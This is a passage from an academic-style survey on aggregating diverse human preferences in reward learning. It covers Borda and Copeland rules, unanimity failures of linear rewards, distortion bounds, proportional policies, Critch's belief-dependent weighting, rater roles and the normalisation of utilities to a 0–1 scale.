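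*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. A developer can change the rule without meaning to. If the developer replaces the labels on each pair with the majority's label before fitting the model, H wins both its comparisons and ranks first. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this procedure follows the Copeland rule, which counts pairwise majorities, and so always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. The paper adds that many data sets contain only one label per pair, and that ordinary training then has the same property. But with one label, the "majority" is a single rater, so if a randomly drawn rater compares H with F, F gets the label 40% of the time.

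Because the Borda count depends on which alternatives raters compare, adding a reworded copy of one response can change the winner. If 70 raters in 100 are like A, H wins 70% of its comparisons and F wins 65%. If a reworded copy of G is added, H still wins 70%, but F wins 77% because everyone prefers it to both versions of G. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are close to many others, though the developer must then decide which responses count as close.

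Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by mislabelling. In the group of 60 and 40, suppose the raters who are like A falsely mark G as better than F. F's count falls to 40%, G's rises to 50%, and H wins with 60%, which is the result those raters wanted.

### When a unanimous preference loses

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, since F gets a higher count than G if every rater prefers F. But the result about Bradley–Terry scores assumes that each response can receive any score, whereas a real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a model whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a network. They prove that for a broad family of training losses, including Bradley–Terry's, the fitted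 model can score F below G even when every rater prefers F.

Their construction needs two features. Three responses have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty percent of raters value both features equally, so they rank the responses in that order. The other 40% want only less of the first feature, so they rank them in reverse. The best-fitting reward is then a positive multiple of the first feature and ignores the second. Adding a near-copy of each response hardly changes this reward. The copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.01, 0.02). The larger group prefers this copy to the original because its features add up to 0.01 rather than 0, and the smaller group prefers it because it has less of the first feature. The fitted reward still scores the copy below the original, even though both groups prefer it.

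Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute this to disagreement between raters, which keeps the parameters small because the loss heavily penalises large score differences whenever a rater took the other side. With the parameters limited in this way, the fit favours comparisons that are common or that involve very different responses, and a unanimous preference between two similar responses has little influence. In the construction above, the mistake is also tiny, since near-identical responses get near-identical scores. The theorem shows that such mistakes can occur, but not how often they do or how much they matter.

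Ge and colleagues propose a procedure that ranks responses without comparing utilities between people. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. If a linear reward can match the majority preference on every pair, the resulting ranking does too. However, the procedure assumes that a linear reward can represent each rater's own ranking.

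Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model does not guarantee unanimity, which can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width if their parameters are suitably bounded. They do guarantee unanimity for linear rewards when the compared responses differ equally often in every direction of the feature space and always by the same distance. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent set of majorities. Few data sets meet this condition, though a developer could move towards it by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy also acknowledge that large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously. Their main application treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, and with three voters unanimity is common enough to matter.

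Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the features and labels as given and measure how far a linear reward must bend. They add an adjustment $\varepsilon_c$ to each response's score,

$$r(c)=\langle\theta,x_c\rangle+\varepsilon_c,$$

and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies both unanimity and majority preferences, dropping some majorities if they form a cycle. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can put the middle one first. With $\theta=1$, raising its score by 1.001 does so.

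Each adjustment applies to a particular response, so the adjustments can't help score a new one. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and the developer then uses only the linear part to score responses. This version produced 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model on the Machine Deliberation data set. Most of the violations remained, which suggests that much of the conflict comes from limits on what the features can express.

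Richer features also have a drawback when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. A Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to predict each two-thirds majority. The three gaps would add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but the gap between a response and itself must be zero.

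Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first is the information lost when different responses have the same features, which richer features reduce. The second is the error from forcing the remaining comparisons into one ranking, which tends to grow as richer features expose more preference cycles. In tests on joke ratings, sushi preferences and chatbot answers, a medium number of features often gave the lowest total error. So a larger representation may describe disagreement between raters better, but a developer cannot count on it to resolve that disagreement.

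### Ranking whole policies

Alamdari and colleagues apply voting to policies instead of responses. They assume that each person's reward function is known up to its scale, and they rank a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person finds worse:

$$\text{rank}_i(\pi)=\frac{\text{volume of policies worse than }\pi\text{ for person }i}{\text{volume of all policies}}.$$

In a task with many steps, a policy can be described by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. Its rank for a person depends on the volume that worse policies occupy in the space of those frequencies. Doubling the person's rewards doesn't change which policies are worse, so the rank stays the same.

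If F, G and H are the only possible responses to a single prompt, the policies form a triangle with one response at each corner and mixtures of them everywhere else. A prefers always giving F to half of the policies in the triangle, so A ranks that policy at 50%. B likes F best, so B ranks it at 100%.

| Policy | A's rank | B's rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always F | 50% | 100% | 1.50 |
| Always H | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
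| Always G | 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| F five times in six, otherwise H | 65% | 93% | 1.58 |
| F 69% of the time, otherwise H | 76% | 76% | 1.52 |

Adding the ranks gives a version of the Borda count, and the fourth policy has the highest sum. The last policy maximizes the lower of the two ranks. Quantile fairness uses the same idea, requiring everyone to rank the policy above a given share of the alternatives. Alamdari and colleagues found it especially appealing in their experiments. They also adapt a rule that lets, for example, any 60% of people block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% of policies to it.

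Relative utilitarianism is also unaffected when someone's rewards double, so that property alone does not favour ranks. Relative utilitarianism treats distances on a 0–1 scale as equal between people, while the rank-based approach treats shares of the possible policies as equal. Those shares depend on how many responses there are. If the chatbot could also give a reworded copy of G, A's rank for always giving F would rise from 50% to 75%, although the copy offers nothing new. People who find the 0–1 scale arbitrary may well find these shares arbitrary too. Several of the voting rules are also computationally hard to apply to policies.

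### Keeping the disagreement in the output

A vote usually produces one winner, and the result doesn't reflect what the losing side preferred. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses with almost equal support, such as 51% and 49%. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, RLHF would give the first response every time. So would Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise votes. If support for the first response fell by two percentage points, both methods would give the second response every time.

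Kim and colleagues propose that a response's probability should be at least some fixed fraction of the share of raters who rank it first. The fully proportional version picks a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite response. Pairwise labels do not always determine how many raters rank each response first, so their method finds the shares consistent with the labels and builds a policy from those. In the group of 60 raters like A and 40 like B, the labels do determine the shares. Raters who rank H first prefer it in every comparison, so their share cannot exceed H's lowest win rate, which is 60%. The limits for F and G are 40% and 0%. Since the shares must add up to 100%, 60% of raters rank H first and 40% rank F first. A fully proportional chatbot would give H to 60% of users and F to the rest.

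The approach also limits what a group can gain by mislabelling. Under the Borda count, raters like A could take H from never being chosen to always being chosen. Kim and colleagues require a cap on this gain that rises with the group's size and reaches 100% only if the group is the whole population.

Another method uses several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a weighted set of reward functions such that, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that rank one response higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. With equal numbers of raters like A and B, two equally weighted functions, one ranking H, F, G and the other F, G, H, would match perfectly. The method does not require knowing who gave which label.

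Finding a set of reward functions that exactly matches raters' votes is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares. But a number of functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to match the votes with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, however many raters there are. A training method that adds one reward model at a time to correct the remaining error matched raters' votes better than the best possible single reward could. A developer can then train one policy per reward function and show users several answers, let users choose a policy, or select a policy at random.

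Proportional methods make the most sense for disagreements about values. If 30% of raters overestimate how many readers will keep up a home routine, a proportional chatbot may act on their error for 30% of its users. The labels do not show whether those raters made this error or simply value independence more.

### What votes leave out

When equal numbers of raters share A's preferences and B's, the vote between G and H is a tie. The vote doesn't take into account the sizes of A's gain (0.2) and B's loss (0.15), so it would still be a tie if B lost 0.6. The Borda count does rank H above G, but only because A prefers H to F and nobody prefers G to F.

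Siththaranjan and colleagues give a higher-stakes example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training on their labels makes the chatbot mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

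Labels carry some information about how strong a preference is if raters make mistakes, because people are more likely to mislabel a close call. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula $\sigma(\beta\times\text{difference in utility})$ with $\beta=5$. A then marks H as better than G 73% of the time, and B marks G as better 68% of the time. Across both groups, H wins 53% of the comparisons, which reflects A's stronger preference. This works only if $\beta$ is the same for everyone, and that assumption again puts raters' utilities on a common scale, through their error rates.

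Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this model to calculate how much average utility a method can lose. Its *distortion* is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, in the worst case over all populations with utilities between 0 and 1. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what was possible. If each rater labels only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

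$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 for $\beta=5$ and about 5 for $\beta=10$. More reliable labels make the worst case worse, because they leave fewer mistakes from which to infer strength.

The proof uses a population whose labels contain no information. Suppose about 20% of raters give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the remaining 80% give the special response 0 and the others 0.1. With $\beta=5$, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every response wins half its comparisons against every other. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the rest have 0.08, but no method can identify the special response from the labels. If there are many responses, any method will almost certainly choose one of the others, whose average utility is lower by a factor of about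 2.5.

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. The Borda count, and hence ordinary RLHF without a penalty, does worse. When $\beta$ is large, its distortion is at least about $\beta$, which is roughly twice the minimum. Its distortion is at most the square of the expression above.

RLHF's guarantee weakens much further when the policy has to stay near its starting point. Again with $\beta=5$, suppose 97.5% of raters value three responses at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 2.5% value them at 0, 1 and 0. The first response has an average utility of 0.195 and the second only 0.025. Both nearly always lose to the third, but the second beats it slightly more often, 3.1% of the time against 3.0%, because a few raters strongly prefer it. If the third response appears in comparisons 500 times as often as either of the others, these rare wins determine the scores, and the second response scores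 higher than the first. This does no harm if the chatbot can give the third response. But if its starting policy almost never does, and the penalty prevents a large change, training chooses between the first two and picks the second, despite its lower average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because it compares the policy directly with the other policies that the limit allows.

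These are worst cases, and losses on real preferences can be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, then tested the results on ratings they had held back. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. Their method reduced this to 1.08 and can give different groups different responses, but the developer must know which groups each user belongs to. The method extends the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap, and the loss nearly vanishes for groups whose members share a favourite.

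Distortion is a drawback only if average utility measures something, and someone who thinks that utilities have no common scale can deny that it does. But that person will also find it hard to say what is wrong with the college chatbot, because the complaint is that some students lose more than others gain.

Information about beliefs is lost whether or not raters' utilities are put on a common scale. Alamdari and colleagues let each person's reward function combine "subjective beliefs" with values, and a vote for F looks the same whether it comes from A's optimism or B's pessimism. Suppose both raters learn that 30% of readers keep up the routine. F is then worth 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B, while G is still worth 0.8 to each, so both prefer G. With equal numbers of each type, F's Borda count falls from 75% to 25% and G's rises from 25% to 75%. A developer who kept only the old votes could not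 predict this reversal and would have to ask the raters again.

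## Should a rater's beliefs change the rater's weight?

A developer who records what raters expect, as well as which responses they prefer, can later check who was right and give the more accurate raters more weight. The four conditions behind belief-weighted relative utilitarianism permit this, but belief irrelevance, which keeps beliefs out of the ranking of constant acts, rules it out. One argument for changing the weights comes from research on AI systems with more than one owner, where the changes follow from what the owners themselves would prefer rather than from the idea that accuracy deserves a reward.

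### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each assigns a utility of 30 to getting the whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

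A robot that used fixed weights after seeing the cake would not follow that plan. With a weight of $r$ on Alice and $1-r$ on Bob, giving Alice everything scores $30r$, halving scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores $30(1-r)$. None of these scores depends on the cake's colour, so the robot halves every cake if $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3 and gives every cake to the same person if $r$ is outside that range. Even at the two boundaries, where options tie, one owner can expect no more than 20.

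The general result first appeared in Critch (2017), *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. It concerns Pareto-optimal policies, meaning policies that can't be made better for one person without making them worse for another. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, describes this as there being no other agent that both people would prefer to use.

Suppose a chatbot will see whether an event $E$ occurs and then give response $\pi_E$ if it does and $\pi_{\bar E}$ if it does not. Because the chatbot can also choose at random between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the raters' expected utilities $V_i$ for some weights $w_i$. Let $U_i$ be rater $i$'s expected utility from a response once the rater knows whether $E$ occurred. Then

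$$\begin{aligned}\sum_i w_iV_i(\pi)&=\sum_i w_i\big[p_i(E)\,U_i(\pi_E)+p_i(\bar E)\,U_i(\pi_{\bar E})\big]\\&=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(E)\,U_i(\pi_E)+\sum_i w_i\,p_i(\bar E)\,U_i(\pi_{\bar E}),\\\text{so }\pi_E&\text{ must maximise }\sum_i w_i\,p_i(E)\,U_i(\cdot).\end{aligned}$$

The last step works because the chatbot can choose its two responses separately. After $E$, rater $i$'s weight is therefore $w_i\,p_i(E)$, the starting weight times the probability the rater gave to $E$. After a series of observations, the second factor is the probability the rater gave to the whole series. If all raters share the same beliefs, this factor is the same for everyone, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's rule.

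In the back-pain example, suppose the chatbot learns whether a user kept up an earlier home routine before it chooses between the nurse call (G) and the pharmacist (H). With the raters' usual forecasts, equal starting weights become 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B if the user kept it up, and the reverse if not. The chatbot chooses H when A's weight is above 3/7, so it offers H to users who kept up the routine and G to those who didn't. In advance, this plan is worth 0.98 to A and 0.785 to B, while a coin toss between G and H is worth 0.9 and 0.725. Both raters prefer the plan, even though the user's past habits have no bearing on either service, because each gets their preferred service in the case they consider likely.

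Critch mainly wants to make shared control attractive. If two countries cannot agree on how a powerful AI system should serve both of them, they may race to build separate ones, leaving less time for safety.

### How quickly one rater takes over

Each time the chatbot sees a user follow the routine, A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of nine, and each time a user doesn't, it shrinks by the same factor. If six of ten users follow the routine, the ratio becomes 81 to 1, so A has almost 99% of the weight. Yet the observed rate of 60% is also far from A's forecast of 90%. A gains weight because A's forecast is less wrong than B's, and with enough users B would have practically no weight.

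Raters who allow that they may be wrong about the rate lose weight more slowly. Suppose A and B both started with no view of the rate, then A saw eight patients keep up a routine and B saw eight give up. Bayes' rule gives the same forecasts for the next user as before, 0.9 and 0.1. But after six of ten users keep up the routine, A's weight would be about 0.86.

But if this is why A and B disagree, they should share their evidence. Between them they have seen eight patients follow a routine and eight give up, so both would estimate 50% and have nothing to bet on. Critch assumes that the parties have already done this, know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Raters who label alone and never learn what the others think don't meet that assumption. Critch leaves the exchange of information as an open problem, but suggests that one party might accept a lower weight in return for what the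 other knows.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built an agent of this kind to serve two parties in a small grid world. The first party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five fails. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second party had given eight successes in a row a probability of $0.8^8$, or about 17%, so the first party's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover.

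Desai and colleagues also simulated how the losing party would judge its prospects as the agent moved. In the first run, the second party expected the agent to reach goal 2 until the agent turned. In the second run, the first party knew after one move that it had lost. Desai and colleagues worry that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The agent behaved as the theorem predicts, but the experiment supplied both parties' beliefs in advance, and raters rarely state theirs so exactly.

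### When a bad forecast costs a say over values

After one user gives up on a routine, A's weight falls to 0.1 and the chatbot switches from H to G. This removes most of A's influence over a choice that doesn't involve routines, even though the chatbot learned nothing about which service is better. In a deployed chatbot, the loss could extend much further, because the formula applies to everything the system does after the observation. Taken literally, the formula would let a bad guess about back pain reduce a rater's influence over answers about grief or politics.

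In Critch's proof, this happens because the policy is the best one for an imaginary agent that is unsure whether A is right about both the forecasts and the utility to maximise, or B is. Evidence for one party's forecasts then also counts as evidence for that party's values. Critch calls this link a fiction and acknowledges that many would consider it a type error to mix "is" and "ought" in this way. The argument for shifting weights therefore depends on consent, since both parties prefer the bet, and not on accurate people having better values.

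The argument depends on whether that consent should count. Alice and Bob both like the cake policy only because their forecasts contradict each other. To expect more than 20, Alice must think red is more than two-thirds likely and Bob must think it is less than one-third likely, so no shared belief could justify both preferences. The policy therefore fails the no-betting test of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, and anyone who discounts spurious unanimity can reject the shift in weights. Averaging the raters' forecasts before updating them also rewards accuracy, but it leaves the weights on values unchanged.

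The argument from consent is also weaker for raters than for owners. Alice and Bob could each buy their own robot, so terms that both find worse could end the joint project. Raters do not bargain over the policy, and they usually have no share in the result. In a published review of the paper by Desai and colleagues (NeurIPS 2018), a referee doubted that even owners would insist on Pareto optimality, because people often favour a fairer arrangement. Critch considers Pareto optimality insufficient on its own, since a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal.

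The cake example suggests that weighting by accuracy can reward a party for misreporting its beliefs. Another referee thought it would discourage cheating, because each party gains by providing a model that predicts well. Suppose Alice is still 90% sure of red but reports 50%, while Bob reports his true belief. With equal starting weights, Alice's weight after a red cake is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and she still gets the whole cake. After a green cake it is 0.5/1.4, or 0.36, which is now enough to get her half. Her expected utility, by her true belief, rises from 27 to 29. Bob's, by his own belief, falls from 27 to 18, less than he would get if the robot always halved the cake. Critch lists incentives to misreport beliefs among the problems that still need a solution.

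### Starting weights and later weights

Belief irrelevance is compatible with Critch's formula because it applies to comparisons between groups with the same tastes but different beliefs, while the formula applies to a single group as evidence arrives. The table shows three groups that share the tastes of A and B but differ in their beliefs. The service that each weight favours is in brackets.

| Forecast that a user follows (A, B) | A's starting weight | After the user follows | After the user gives up |
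|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 (H) | 0.9 (H) | 0.1 (G) |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.5 (H) | 0.55 (H) | 0.45 (H) |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5 (H) | 0.5 (H) | 0.5 (H) |

All three groups start with equal weights, as belief irrelevance and anonymity require. Their weights later diverge because their members made different forecasts. A developer can accept both principles by applying the rule once, before any observations, to complete plans for what the chatbot will do in each case. Relative utilitarianism with equal weights then produces exactly the shifts in the table. Critch's theorem holds for any starting weights, so it gives no reason to favour optimists or pessimists at the outset.

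The conflict returns if the developer applies the rule from scratch after each observation. The weights would reset to equal every time, and the robot would halve every cake, although both owners would have preferred the bet. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, argues against this. A rational individual should look forward and ignore the past, but Hayashi finds this principle unappealing for groups and requires later welfare judgments to respect earlier ones.

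This requirement is persuasive if the earlier judgment was a deal that the parties understood and accepted, but less so if the raters never made one. Once everyone knows that the user gave up, A and B differ only in their tastes. A developer who thought the original bet was spurious has no promise to keep and can reasonably return to equal weights.

### Three reasons to count a rater's judgment

The right weight also depends on why the developer consults raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority.

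Raters in the first role apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose selection process counted against prospective raters who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Weighting these raters by their beliefs isn't unfair to them, because someone whose expectations differ from the designers' is a poor stand-in for the designers. But the raters' own values don't matter either, so there is little reason to add up their utilities.

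Raters who provide evidence count because their answers are informative. If the question is factual, such as whether a medication dose is correct, Coyne recommends choosing raters for their expertise, and weighting them by past accuracy is a natural extension. If the question is what a community believes or prefers, such as whether it finds certain words offensive, the usual approach is to poll a representative group. Being wrong about home routines doesn't make a rater's tastes less typical, so reducing that rater's weight would distort the poll. The exception is a rater asked to predict what the community thinks, because the developer then needs accuracy about the community.

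When raters have authority, their judgments count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares a randomly chosen, representative group of raters to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree with them. Weighting raters by accuracy suits this role badly, since legislators do not lose part of their vote after a poor forecast. The group could still adopt a plan that depends on later evidence, including a bet like the one between Alice and Bob, but its members would have to choose that plan themselves.

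Some combinations of roles make sense. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives to juries, whose verdicts people have reason to follow both because they are likely to be correct and because jurors are randomly selected. Other combinations defeat their own purpose, such as recruiting raters to represent the public and then removing those who disagree with the designers.

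Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own way of choosing raters, instructing them and combining their judgments. Factual accuracy would call for the evidence model, politically controversial topics for the authority model, and tone mainly for the extension model.

For back pain, the share of users who keep up a routine is a factual matter, so a developer could weight raters' forecasts by their track records. Reasonable people persistently disagree about how much it matters to manage alone instead of seeing a clinician. Coyne thinks extension or authority can suit such questions, but evidence cannot. If the developer chooses authority, A and B keep equal weights on values however badly either predicts. The resulting design is much the same as a separate forecaster and value model, but the raters' role justifies it, rather than a theorem about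 combining preferences.

The split requires separate questions about forecasts and values. It also uses more computing power, and the developer must still decide how much each dimension counts when they conflict. Coyne suggests asking which of the three roles should settle that decision too.

### Silencing a group through its beliefs

If starting weights may depend on beliefs, a developer can reduce a group's influence without mentioning the group. Suppose 80 of 100 raters think a user has a 20% chance of following a home routine. The other 20 come from a community with a strong tradition of self-care and put the chance at 90%. The average forecast is 34%. The developer halves a rater's weight for every ten percentage points between that rater's forecast and the average, which sounds like a sensible precaution against outliers. Each rater from the community then has about one-eighteenth the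 weight of a rater outside it, and the community's share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 1.3%.

The community would lose influence over values as well. A response that raised each member's utility by 0.5 and lowered everyone else's by 0.1 would win if the community had a 20% share, by 0.10 to 0.08, but would lose heavily if it had 1.3%. The formula does not depend on utilities and treats raters with the same belief alike, so it satisfies the four conditions behind the belief-weighted sum. Belief irrelevance protects the community here because it rules out the formula.

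The formula also penalises disagreement regardless of who is right. Under Critch's formula, the community would instead start with its full 20%. Its share would rise to 53% after one user followed the routine and fall to 3% after one gave up. Accuracy-based weights can therefore help a minority that knows something the majority does not, but they can also leave a minority with almost no influence because it is wrong about the facts, even if it has legitimate values of its own.

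Publishing the formula before collecting any judgments would prevent some abuses. The developer could not change it after seeing the votes or pick a different one for each prompt, and outsiders who knew the groups' forecasts could calculate each group's share. But a developer may already know from surveys or earlier labels what each group expects, and can design the formula accordingly. With accuracy-based weights, the developer could also test raters mainly on questions that one group tends to get wrong. And a published formula would show raters how to gain by misreporting their beliefs, as Alice did. Publishing each group's total share and letting an independent body choose the test questions would address the first two problems, but not the misreporting.

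Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public but keeps much of the control, so the raters seem partly responsible for harmful answers. Belief-dependent weights could have this effect even if the company published them, because people might mistake a formula about forecasts for a neutral technical choice when it actually determines whose values count.

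## Does a 0–1 scale make different people's utilities comparable?

Equal weights protect a group of raters only if one point on their scales is worth as much as one point on everyone else's. The sum and relative maximin both rely on this assumption once each rater's worst outcome is set to 0 and best to 1. The assumption can mean that the numbers measure welfare, so two people who each get their best outcome are equally well off. It can also mean only that the numbers give everyone an equal say, even if some people have much more at stake than others.

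### Equal welfare

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that one popular theory of welfare leads to the 0–1 scale. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo, 2026) contains a summary of his argument that was written by the AI model Claude and that Hausman called accurate. On this theory, a person's welfare is the extent to which the world matches that person's preferences. Suppose Ira and Jill each get the outcome they rank lowest. The world then matches neither person's preferences at all, so on this theory Jill cannot be worse off than Ira. Anyone who says Jill's worst outcome is lower than Ira's must be using some other measure, such as pain. The same reasoning applies to their best outcomes. The argument requires each person's utility to have an upper and a lower limit, but it does not rely on any claim about fairness.

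Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options in one decision. He concedes that, as a result, someone who is good at imagining bliss counts as worse off than someone with the same life and less imagination.

He discusses four critics of the scale:

- Peter Hammond compares a greedy person with an undemanding one. If each gets 90% of their maximum utility, the greedy person gets far more.
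- John Rawls objects that a society could raise its total by teaching people to have simple desires.
- James Griffin thinks it is just false that everyone's life reaches the same peaks and valleys.
- Amartya Sen points to people with a lower capacity for satisfaction, and to rival scales, such as one on which each person's utilities add up to 1.

Hausman largely accepts the critics' intuitions but thinks they count against the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction, not against the 0–1 scale. If that theory were true, he argues, the scale would be the right way to compare welfare. Since the resulting comparisons are ethically implausible, he concludes that welfare must be something else. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman fails to show that the 0–1 scale is the only way to compare preferences. She adds that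 his test, which rejects any account of welfare that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, could also undermine other plausible accounts.

In the back-pain example, rater A may think the choice of service makes only a slight difference in convenience, while rater B thinks the worst outcome could leave a user disabled. The 0–1 scale still gives both raters a range of exactly one point, so the sum lets A's preference for the pharmacist (H) outweigh B's preference for the nurse call (G).

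### Equal say

Someone who only wants everyone to have an equal say can accept that B has more at stake and still use the 0–1 scale. The impartiality axiom of Karni and Weymark fits this reading, as does a theorem by Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Peitler and Schlag prove it without measuring how much anyone would gain. For each person, they imagine an option that this person likes best and everyone else likes least. If names and labels make no difference, all these options must be equally good for the group. Moving any one person from worst to best therefore counts the same, so everyone's 0–1 utilities get equal weight.

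This reading suits the sum better than maximin. A sum gives each rater the same maximum influence, which is a form of equality. The usual reason for maximin is concern for whoever is worst off, but a score of 0.65 does not show that a rater is badly off unless the scale measures welfare. Sprumont's *On relative egalitarianism* instead defends leximin on 0–1 utilities with the fairness argument for coin tosses, and notes that the rule requires no information about individuals beyond their preferences.

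### One extra outcome can change the ranking

On either reading, the scale depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a long hospital stay, which none of the three responses would cause. A, who values independence, places it as far below a clinic visit (*b*) as the clinic visit is below managing alone (*a*). B places it between the worst and best outcomes already on the list. A's range doubles, so rescaling it to 0–1 halves the differences within it. On the new scale, A values the nurse call at 0.9 and the pharmacist at 1, and the equal-weight sum puts G ahead of H.

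Suppose the developer instead adds the loss of all access to clinics. It becomes B's worst outcome and doubles B's range, and it falls within A's existing range. This time the sum's ranking stays the same, but maximin ranks G and H differently.

| List of outcomes | Sum for F | for G | for H | Minimum for F | for G | for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
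| With a long hospital stay | 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| With loss of access to clinics | 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.825 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.825 |

Independence of inessential expansions covers only new outcomes that leave everyone's best and worst outcomes unchanged. Each of these additions changes someone's worst outcome, so the condition doesn't prevent these reversals.

Less extreme additions can also reverse the rankings. In the sum, G overtakes H once the new outcome lies more than a third of A's original range below A's original worst outcome. Under maximin, H overtakes G once the new outcome lies more than three quarters of B's original range below B's original worst outcome. The sum's ranking changes because a longer range reduces a rater's weight. Maximin's ranking changes because a new worst outcome raises all of the rater's other scores, so the rater seems better off and gets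 less protection.

Choosing the list therefore has much the same effect as choosing the weights. If the developer stretches A's range enough, the sum ranks the responses F, G, H. The original list gives F, H, G, and stretching B's range enough gives H, F, G, as the specialist's home visit did earlier. These are all the orders that respect the raters' shared preference for F over G. A developer can therefore promise equal weights and still get any of these orders by adding or removing outcomes that will never happen.

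### The menu or the whole setting

Peitler and Schlag raise this problem with Sprumont's theorems about uncertainty, which take the list of relevant outcomes as given. Without further restrictions, they argue, a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking the list. They propose normalising over a fixed set instead, either the options that are feasible now (the menu) or every option that could arise in situations of that kind (the setting).

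Normalising over the menu and normalising over the setting each weaken one of Kenneth Arrow's conditions. Under Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, as they read it, the ranking of a menu must not depend on preferences about options outside it. They add that Arrow also assumed menu independence, under which removing an option from the menu never changes the ranking of the rest. Normalising over the menu keeps the first condition and weakens the second, while normalising over the setting does the opposite. The weakened condition still applies to any option that each person finds exactly as good as some lottery over the others, so only options that somebody finds better or worse than all the others can affect the ranking.

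The theorems concern options with agreed probabilities and require at least $2n+4$ possible options for $n$ people, or 404 for 200 raters. With fewer than $2n+1$ options, other rules satisfy the same conditions.

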